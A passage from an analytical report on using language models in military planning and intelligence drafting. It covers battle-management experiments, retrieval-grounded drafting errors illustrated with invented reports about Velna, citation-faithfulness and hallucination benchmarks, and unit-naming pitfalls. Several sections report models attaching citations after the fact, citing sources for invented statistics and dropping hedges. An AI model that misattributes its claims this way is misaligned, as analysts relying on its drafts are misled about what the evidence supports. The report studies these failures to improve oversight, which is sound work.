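DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as an attack along several routes with supporting aircraft, or new bases for displaced aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" and that it took under a minute to produce them. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, said his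 team observed no hallucinations.

These are the strongest published figures for model drafting, but several features of the experiment favoured the AI tools. Ohlund described some of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its software could read. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only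 one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The 97% figure is for one of the seven tools, and Henley gives no figure for the others. The account does not say who judged the plans or which tools were language models. A program that searches for the best route has no tendency to invent a source, so a staff could not infer anything about its chatbot from such a program's lack of hallucinations. The simulation also could not fully include weather, and people added its effects by hand, so the tools probably had fewer chances to repeat the infrared mistake.

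Henley describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would seem to include the 3% of the best tool's plans that failed. One participant also called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions". Ohlund presumably counted only gross fabrications.

The results apply best to friendly courses of action drafted from a short, complete and trusted file. A reviewer can test those plans against the planner's own fuel, aircraft and missiles, which are known. Enemy courses of action are harder to check because the enemy's resources are partly unknown, some of the reporting may be deception, and the enemy may do something that nothing in the file suggests. A staff should not let a model draft enemy courses of action just because it scored well on friendly ones.

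Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that the most recent exercise in the series tested how Air Force and Space Force battle management fit together, and that it supported a model in which the government owns the resulting tools.

### Summaries and judgments

Summaries seem like a natural task for a language model, and some units already use models to write them. The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis-response force that spent much of 2024 in the Pacific, used generative AI on classified and unclassified systems to summarise situation reports. Another tool, from the company Vannevar Labs, searched foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarised them, and officers presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". Maj. Victor Castro and Capt. Kristin Enzenauer described this work to reporters, according to DefenseScoop's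 *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*.

The Marines used the tools in their everyday work, with no hand-written summaries for comparison and no published error count. Their experience supports the claim that the tools save staff work, but it provides little evidence about their accuracy. The media digest was a sensible place to start because an officer can open the article behind each line, and nobody launches an operation because of press coverage of the unit. The situation reports were riskier because a summary that misplaces a friendly platoon by one valley can put it under its own side's fire.

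A small Finnish test had a similar result. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, a handbook, a passage from it and a mission report. They judged that Copilot summarised them well and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats, but they did not count errors. When they asked again on another day which kinds of military document would benefit from a summary, Copilot gave a different list for no apparent reason. Two shifts in one headquarters could therefore get different summaries of the same file, and the staff might not notice unless they kept both.

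Models do worse when they have to judge what a document means. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to classify the political objectives of historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Not every disagreement is an error, because historians dispute such objectives too, and the summary doesn't report how often a second human team would have agreed with the first. Even so, a staff would be unlikely to accept an analyst who disagreed with the rest of the section about the enemy's aims four times in ten without telling them.

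Summaries of foreign media can become judgments without anyone intending it. It is easy to check that three newspapers mentioned a unit, but calling the coverage hostile is an opinion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, calls this kind of sentiment analysis highly subjective and says people would also struggle to judge sentiment from media alone. A digest could leave that judgment to the officer who presents it.

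### What supporters and sceptics accept

The best argument for letting models draft is that human drafts also contain errors. The planners in DASH 3 failed on about half their options when they were hurried and working outside their specialty, and headquarters staffs at war often work under those conditions. For some jobs, the better drafter can be a tool that has processed all 20 pages and does not make mistakes from fatigue, such as forgetting the range of a missile battery.

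The other argument for using a model is coverage. Few staffs have enough linguists to read every foreign article that mentions them, so the choice is often between an imperfect digest and none. Teachers at the Army's Command and General Staff College make a related claim about inexperienced planners. According to a Small Wars Journal account (2026) of a November 2025 exercise there, AI raised the students' output and led them to apply doctrine more deeply. That verdict calls for some caution because the college's faculty had championed the tools. In an earlier exercise, the college used a language model to play the headquarters above the students' own, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). That use scores very low on exposure, because a false report in an exercise harms nobody and may be good training.

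Sceptics mainly reply that a model's errors are harder to find than a tired captain's. It takes an expert to spot a wrong sensor in fluent prose, and the tool was supposed to save the expert's time. Khlaaf argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points, no person can sift them all to check the output. This argument is strongest against products that fuse many reports, such as the enemy courses of action, and weak against a summary of nine patrol messages.

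Another objection applies even if the model makes no mistakes. Wilcox and Pfaff point out that officers learn the problem by planning, so a staff that receives a finished plan may not know what to do when it fails. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a Marine Corps University article, adds a warning from Vietnam, where Robert McNamara's Pentagon relied on body counts that did not show how the war was going. Wilcox and Pfaff's argument holds for an estimate or a course of action, but it has little force for repeatedly reformatting a logistics table, because officers learn little from that work.

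The two sides agree on acceptable uses more than their rhetoric suggests. Ohlund does not regard the DASH tools as standalone replacements for planners, and Claude wants a person to confirm that each plan is viable and to make the decision. Among the sceptics, William Barry and Blair Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accept "prudent applications" at the tactical and operational levels, but for strategy they want hybrid systems that combine language models with rule-based software. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think first and then use a model to look for their own blind spots. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes that ChatGPT can take a product from nothing to 70% in seconds but is most useful when somebody who knows the subject uses it to take one from 95% to 100%. Wilcox and Pfaff, both critics,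 had Gemini write the abstract of their commentary, which one of them then lightly edited.

A model can safely polish a staff product only once somebody has checked the content. After the Chinese ship report, staffs have good reason to do that check before they ask a model to format the product.

There is still disagreement over using models for first drafts and over using agents. Air University reports that a 2025 paper by Capt. Jonathan Nicholson recommended systems that fetch documents before answering, but wanted wide deployment to wait until research had solved problems with cost, data and security. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil that December without waiting for that research. According to a wargaming paper hosted by Scale AI, which sells Donovan, agents are mature enough for "scaled—if bounded—adoption," although experiments have produced too little comparative evidence. Wilcox and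 Metcalf object that an agent combines tasks that its underlying model could not do reliably one at a time.

For the products at the top of the exposure table, the sceptics have the stronger case. A planner who wants a model's help with enemy courses of action can write two or three first, then ask the model what they overlook. If it proposes a fourth, the planner can investigate it before adding it to the estimate. In a target nomination file, a person should write the lines that say what the building is, where it stands and who is inside, taking each from the report itself, while the model fills in the standard headings. For digests and daily summaries, however, the volume of reporting justifies a model's first draft, as long as the model works from the reports and the reader can get back to them.

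## Drafting from source documents, and the unsupported claims that remain

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to make a model work from the reports. A system fetches documents, and the model writes its answer from them. The purpose is to ground the draft, which means tying each statement to a document that supports it. RAG helps most against fabrications, because the model no longer has to produce a unit's location from patterns in its training text. It helps much less against unsupported claims, which cite real reports that do not support them.

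### Four reports and one draft

Suppose that on 10 April the staff watching Velna asks its system whether enemy tanks can cross the river there and whether anything suggests they will. The file contains four invented reports.

| Report | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Patrol, 2 April | The Velna bridge is intact and can carry tanks. |
| 2. Drone, 9 April | Centre span of the road bridge is down. Twelve tanks in the woods south of the town. |
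| 3. Intercepted call, 9 April | An officer of the 41st Tank Battalion asks for fuel by Friday. He does not say where. |
| 4. Resident, 10 April | About thirty tanks in the woods south of Velna. They may be getting ready to leave. Trucks at the sawmill are carrying big metal floats. |

The system returns this paragraph. The letters mark its errors.

> Nobody has reported bridging equipment near Velna (a). The bridge in the town can carry tanks (Report 1) (b). Thirty tanks are in the woods to the south (Report 4) (c), where the 41st Tank Battalion will refuel by Friday (Report 3) (d). The tanks are getting ready to leave (Report 4) (e). A full enemy tank battalion has 31 tanks (Report 4) (f).

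Every citation leads to a real report, and an officer in a hurry would probably accept the paragraph.

### Where each error enters

The system first splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because search works better on short pieces. A split can separate a statement from the words that limit it. If "He does not say where" lands in a different passage from the request for fuel, the model may receive only the request. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied extracts that AI agents had copied word for word from web pages, and found that 3.8% of the extracts in one system and 6.4% in another had lost context that the full page supplied.

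Next, the system builds an index. Typically a second model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by how closely the two lists match:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's list and *d* is the passage's, and a score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The search returns the passages with the highest scores. An engineer would recognise the resident's "big metal floats" as parts of a floating bridge, but the words resemble nothing in the question. If that passage scores too low, the model receives no mention of bridging equipment and may write that nobody has reported any (a). The evidence shows only that the search found none. Rare names cause similar misses.

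A search can also return something irrelevant, since most systems return their best matches however poor they are. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a legal research tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool cited a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, and attributed it to the invented judge. The search probably matched the words "judge" and "Luther".

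The system then ranks the passages it found by similarity, without accounting for their dates, and keeps the top few. Report 1 nearly repeats the staff's question, so it can outrank the drone's newer line about the missing span. If the newer line drops off the list, the draft includes the outdated claim that the bridge can carry tanks (b), which Report 1 supports. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a time limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit scores almost the same against both versions.

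Even if both passages reach the model, their order may matter. In tests on the DeepHalluBench benchmark, cited in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), research agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. A model may therefore favour an old claim copied into five summaries over one new report that contradicts it.

The system places the surviving passages in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction such as "answer from these documents". Here two of the passages conflict, because the drone counted twelve tanks and the resident estimated thirty. The draft gives only the larger number (c). Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of documents sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, and treat contradictory documents as insufficient. By that standard, the file is insufficient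 to determine how many tanks there are. The resident may have counted trucks as tanks, or trees may have hidden some tanks from the drone, so a careful draft would give both numbers.

While writing, the model can combine two true reports into a false claim. If one report says the 41st Tank Battalion wants fuel by Friday and another says there are tanks in the woods, the model may write that the 41st is in the woods, though no report places it there (d). In an example from Joren and colleagues, a document showing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not show that Bob was, unless another document says that all her children were born there. At Velna, a photograph of the battalion's markings on one of the tanks could supply the missing link.

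The model can also drop a hedge, as when the resident's "may be getting ready to leave" becomes "are getting ready to leave" (e). Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured this in medicine, where a "possible" pneumonia may call for another scan and a definite one for treatment. They used software to mark 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models summarise the documents or rewrite them for patients. Without a special instruction, the models kept the original degree of uncertainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five expressions into definite statements. The exact rates are uncertain, because the three were cheaper models from 2025 and the software was right in only 82% of a checked sample. These limits are less likely to explain why the models tended to overstate certainty, which is the error that does most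 harm in an estimate.

The last step attaches the citations. Some systems write each citation along with its sentence, while others write the sentence first and then look for a passage that resembles it. Either kind can take a claim from its training text and attach a source to it afterwards. None of the four reports gives the size of a full battalion, but the system linked the figure of 31 to Report 4 because that report mentions about thirty tanks (f). The figure may be right, but a reader would think the resident had supplied it.

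Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually relied on. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a lower rate, roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia, and training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce it. An unfaithful citation often does no harm, because the source may support the sentence anyway. The danger in intelligence work is that the system may write a claim from memory and then cite one report that agrees, leaving the reader unaware of the reports that disagree.

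### How often cited claims lack support

Lawyers encountered this problem before military staffs did. In 2023 and 2024 the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold RAG tools for legal research and advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before testing, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4, without source documents, hallucinated more often than any of them.

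LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was accurate only in that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, citing a different, still valid case that described the old standard. A staff can make the same mistake by citing a current estimate that repeats a location from an expired report. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

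These rates are out of date because the tools ran on models from 2023 and 2024, but studies from 2025 found comparable problems in medicine and news. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements in GPT-4o's medical answers, even when the model could search the web. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

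More recent models still cite pages that do not support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a cited report. Software opened the cited pages, and another model judged whether each page supported the claim. More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the 14 models, and the pages cited by the leading models were usually on the right subject. Depending on the model, the cited pages supported between 24% and 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 reached 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49% and Claude Opus 4.6 54%. The paper dates from May 2026, and all of these models now have successors it did not test.

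Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before writing. The table gives the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, since a model with more passages has more opportunities to attach a fact to the wrong one. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The method probably exaggerates the failures somewhat, because it assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. Those choices do not obviously explain why GPT-5.4 fell so much further than Claude Opus 4.6.

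Other tests give much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, built from real user requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The studies use different questions, models and definitions of support, so none of these figures would transfer to a headquarters. Onweller and colleagues also tested only the public web, whereas a staff searches its own files. A command that wants an error rate for its own system has to have people compare a sample of its drafts with the source reports.

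Hirsch and colleagues examined where errors arise in three open-source multi-agent research systems. In the typical design, one agent searches and copies extracts, another writes notes from several pages, and an orchestrator assembles the report. On 20 questions, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Most of AI-Q's failures were missing or incomplete citations for claims that its agents' material did support, and about 31% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, mostly hallucinated, repeatedly citing sources for precise statistics it had invented.

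The clearest difference in AI-Q was between word-for-word extracts from single pages, of which 3.8% were faulty, and notes that merged several pages, in which 70.8% of the sampled sentences were faulty. A model did the grading and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the figures are approximate, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

None of these tests covers everything a staff needs. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

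### When the file is incomplete or out of date

Adding documents also makes models abstain less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is welcome, because some of the questions could be answered from the documents. But when the documents were insufficient, the models, all from 2024, still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining. They answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by luck, inference or memory. Analysts should be wary even of these correct answers, because the cited documents do not establish them.

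An outdated document can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or platform policy. They tested each model on the questions it had answered correctly by itself, this time supplying one genuine but superseded document. GPT-5.5 no longer answered correctly on 74 of 83 medical questions.

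Telling the models to follow an outdated document raised the share of correct answers lost from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen, two open models. This is a problem for staffs, because "use only the documents supplied" is the obvious instruction against fabrication. Unlike in staff work, the models in the experiment saw the old document without the new one beside it, and they already had the current answer in memory. No model could have last night's tank positions in memory, so a staff's model has nothing to contradict an expired report, and the staff is worse off in that respect.

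### A curated and dated collection

A staff can limit the system's searches to reports the staff has accepted. This would exclude material like the April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, which Google's AI Overview presented as fact in February 2025 (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). It would not exclude a genuine report that is wrong, and *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a draft can faithfully reproduce an inaccurate source.

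Restricting the collection a tool searches reduces the number of questions it can answer fully. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles and guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford team's questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw, which searched wider collections. It still hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI. Curation is therefore worthwhile for keeping out unvetted material, but it does not ensure that the model uses the remaining material correctly.

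In 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document twice, once with a question date when it was still valid and once with a later date. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks successive versions of a document and scored 90% on questions about them, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

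A staff should therefore mark reports with an expiry as well as a date. Somebody has to choose the expiry without knowing when the report will stop being true. A vehicle sighting might expire after twelve hours, while a report on a bridge's condition might expire when a newer observation arrives. If the limit is too short, the system discards information that is still true, and if it is too long, the system keeps using outdated information. Someone also has to mark Report 1 as superseded when Report 2 comes in, even when the staff is busy.

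### Quotation before summary

The staff can instruct the model to first copy out the passages it will use, with report numbers and dates, and then write each sentence from those quotations. A simple text comparison can confirm that every quotation appears in the cited report. A reviewer can then quickly spot changes in meaning, such as a draft saying that a unit is getting ready to leave when the quoted report says it "may be getting ready to leave".

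In the closest published test, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the merged notes in AI-Q with extracts from the cited pages. On 50 questions, the share of claims with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The quality score for the reports hardly changed. The gain in support is not much larger than the margin of error of about four points on each figure, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong. About three claims in ten still lacked adequate support.

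Quotations make the working draft longer and slower to read. They also bring back the problem of splitting, since an exact extract can omit the sentence that qualifies it, so the model should copy whole paragraphs where reports are short. For intelligence staffs, a word-for-word intercept can also reveal how collectors obtained it. The quotations may therefore have to stay in a restricted working file while the released product carries only the paraphrase, which leaves its recipients unable to compare the two.

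### Permission to abstain

A drafting instruction should give the model the exact wording to use when the documents do not answer the question, such as "The reports searched do not mention bridging equipment." If the model instead writes "there is no bridging equipment," it makes a claim about the enemy that the reports do not support.

Simple instructions have a limited effect. Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to AI-Q's prompt banning information without citations, and the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, about as much as with the extracts. Du and colleagues told their models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, but the models still turned some into definite claims. Joren and colleagues instead trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", and these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

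Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate check. One model judged whether the documents contained enough to answer the question, and a small program combined that judgment with the drafting model's own confidence to decide whether to release the answer. This raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. The gain was smaller on the hardest questions, and there was no gain for one model.

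A stricter threshold for answering reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. With a stricter threshold it answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 90%, and the staff avoids 24 false answers but loses 16 true ones. The stricter threshold is better if a false answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a true answer does good. That is clearly the case in a target nomination file. In a digest of foreign newspapers, where an officer will check any interesting item anyway, the staff may prefer to keep the 16 true answers.

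An analyst must also find the other 40 answers another way or leave visible gaps. A commander who receives a page full of gaps may ask for the old settings back.

### Facts and judgements in separate passages

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. In Air University's list of research questions, two Air Force organisations ask how to verify that a language model meets the directive's standards for analysis, including traceability to the underlying sources.

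Separating the passages makes verification easier because each kind of sentence needs a different check. Every sentence in the facts passage should come from one report, so a reviewer can check it by opening that report. The evidence for this choice is indirect and rests mainly on the finding that models make far fewer mistakes with one document than with several. In MS-Agent, for example, only 0.9% of the sampled sentences in one-page summaries contained an error. TrajectoryKit's smaller model erred in 14.9%, so the benefit depends on the model.

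Drafted this way, the Velna paragraph would look like this:

> **Reported.** A drone flight on 9 April showed that the centre span of the road bridge was down (Report 2). A patrol had reported on 2 April that the bridge could carry tanks (Report 1, superseded). The flight also showed twelve tanks in the woods south of the town (Report 2). A resident estimated about thirty on 10 April and said that they "may be getting ready to leave" (Report 4). An officer of the 41st Tank Battalion asked on 9 April for fuel by Friday but did not say where (Report 3). The reports searched do not mention bridging equipment.
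>
> **Judgement.** The analyst writes this part.

The new version is longer and less satisfying to read, because it leaves the number of tanks open and reaches no conclusion. The analyst has to write the judgement, which uses up some of the time the model saved. If the staff has the model draft the judgements too, each one should list the reported facts it relies on, so that a reader can see that the link between the 41st and the woods is a guess.

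None of these four choices would recover the mention of the metal floats, because the search never returned the resident's last sentence. With only four reports, the staff should skip the search and either give the model all of them or read them. With four hundred, the staff has to run several searches in different words, including words a civilian would use, but Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that each extra batch of passages will make unsupported claims more likely.

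## Checking names, units and reported statements

A search for a unit may return nothing because the unit does not exist or because the file spells its name differently. If the model answers anyway, it draws on its training text, where most battalions and nearly all of their officers appear rarely or never. A model can also add plausible words to reported speech where a recording goes quiet or a sentence breaks off.

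### Familiar names and obscure ones

Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb about facts that appear only once implies that models will have trouble with obscure names. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues had already measured this kind of trouble in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), where they counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% correctly when roughly ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when roughly ten thousand were. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of those documents, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, so it is unlikely that obscure questions are harder only for some other reason.

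A model may name the wrong commander for a brigade even if the brigade's Wikipedia page names the right one. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes factual errors to gaps in the training text and to models' failure to learn or retrieve what the text contains. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) isolates the second cause fairly well. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training text, and the test keeps only questions that models still find hard.

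Researchers have also studied how models internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Some patterns became active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. By changing these patterns, the researchers made the model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the patterns in the pretrained model, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently reused them.

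*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but a familiar name suppressed that default. It answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the "known" patterns for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

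The same thing can happen without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it lacked the fact. If military names work the same way, which neither study tested, a model is more likely to invent an answer about a famous division whose new chief of staff has never been in the news than about a unit absent from its training data.

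### Wrong answers and refusals

Two models with about the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, so a single accuracy figure is of little use to a staff. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 by removing faulty and repetitive questions, including most of the 119 about the founding dates of Colombian towns. One remaining question asks how many games a named player appeared in for a college basketball team in one season, a fact about as obscure as the name of a supply battalion's commander in a given year.

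Two other tests are similar. OpenAI uses PersonQA, a set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions on 42 business, scientific, legal and other topics. Its October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed the questions that had become too easy.

The table gives results per 100 questions. Where a publisher did not report the number of wrong answers, it was calculated from the publisher's other figures. The last column includes partial answers for *AA-Omniscience*. The models had no search tools in the SimpleQA Verified and PersonQA tests.

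| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 44 | 1 |
| | GPT-5 | 51 | 44 | 5 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 16 | 65 |
| PersonQA, 2025 | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| AA-Omniscience, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

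Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often when they answered (54% and 56%), but Claude Opus 4 answered about a third of the questions and Gemini answered nearly all of them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 differed in a similar way. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* correctly reported that o3's hallucination rate was about twice o1's, but o3 also gave more right answers because it declined to answer far less often.

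Publishers use the phrase "hallucination rate" for two different calculations. On PersonQA it is the share of all questions that the model got wrong. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a rate of 86% by the second calculation, so GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in 86% of the cases where it did not answer correctly, or about 37% of all questions. By the same calculation, o3's 33% on PersonQA would become 80%. A procurement officer comparing brochures that use different calculations could easily choose the worse model.

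A very low rate can also come from a model that knows little and declines nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny open model, had the lowest rate on the earlier edition of the test, at 1%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By the autumn of 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same edition. Because scores improved so much in under a year, old figures for GPT-4o or o3 are a poor guide to a purchase now.

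On 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Someone drafting a quiz would choose Fable. An officer filling in an order of battle should probably prefer Carbon, because staff will search for a missing entry, whereas a false one spreads into other products.

How often a model declines to answer depends as much on its instructions as on the choice of model. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which covers the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no added instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. To measure recall alone, Epoch added an instruction that asked for a best guess and said that "an uncertain guess is far more useful to me" than an admission of ignorance. Refusals across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.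 An analyst who types "just give me your best estimate of who commands it" is unintentionally giving much the same instruction, and a guess will look like any other answer.

Haas and colleagues found that scores became nearly perfect once the models could use tools such as web search. OpenAI also reports better results for o3 with browsing. These findings give some support to drafting from documents. But every question in the original SimpleQA came with at least two web pages that gave the answer, whereas a staff often asks about officers it has no documents on.

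### Does a rarer language mean more errors?

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), by Saad Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of digital text in that language, after adjusting for answer length. The researchers had six families of open models write long answers in 30 languages, then used a detector (another model, trained to mark false passages) to check the answers against Wikipedia. Answers in the major languages contained more false words in total because they were longer.

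This is good evidence against the simple rule, but weaker evidence that rare languages are safe. The detector was trained partly on machine-translated examples, and people checked its results in only five widely used languages. The questions also came from Wikipedia, which seldom has an article on someone like a garrison town's deputy commander.

The language of a question can matter more than how obscure the question is. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), by Tushar Aggarwal and colleagues, reports a model that correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but repeatedly failed in English and Swahili. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), Omer Goldman and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in one language but not in others. Models struggled to answer in the other languages, even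 when they answered well in the language of the article.

When an officer is known only from his own country's newspapers, an analyst who asks a model about him in English may get a better answer by asking again in the officer's language. If the two answers differ, the model is probably guessing. Matching answers prove less, because both can rest on the same mistaken text.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Shangbin Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that help a model decline when it does not know the answer. The methods had been developed mainly in English, and they performed up to 20.5% worse in languages with little text. A model may therefore invent no more per sentence in such a language and still be worse at declining when it does not know. A staff that has tested its tool's refusals in English would need to repeat the test in the language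 of its sources.

### How one unit or person gets several names

Armies renumber units, and the old numbers remain for years in the text that models learn from. In 2017 China reduced its army's 18 group armies to 13 and numbered the new ones 71 to 83. The 38th, famous since the Korean War, became the 82nd. The old number probably appears far more often in a model's training text, so the model may put the 38th into an estimate about the present, or list both as separate formations.

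Sometimes a unit keeps its number but changes size. Russia's 4th Guards Tank Division became a brigade in 2009 and a division again in 2013. A 2011 document that calls it a brigade is correct for that date, but a summary that combines it with a 2014 document can list one unit as two or give the division a brigade's strength.

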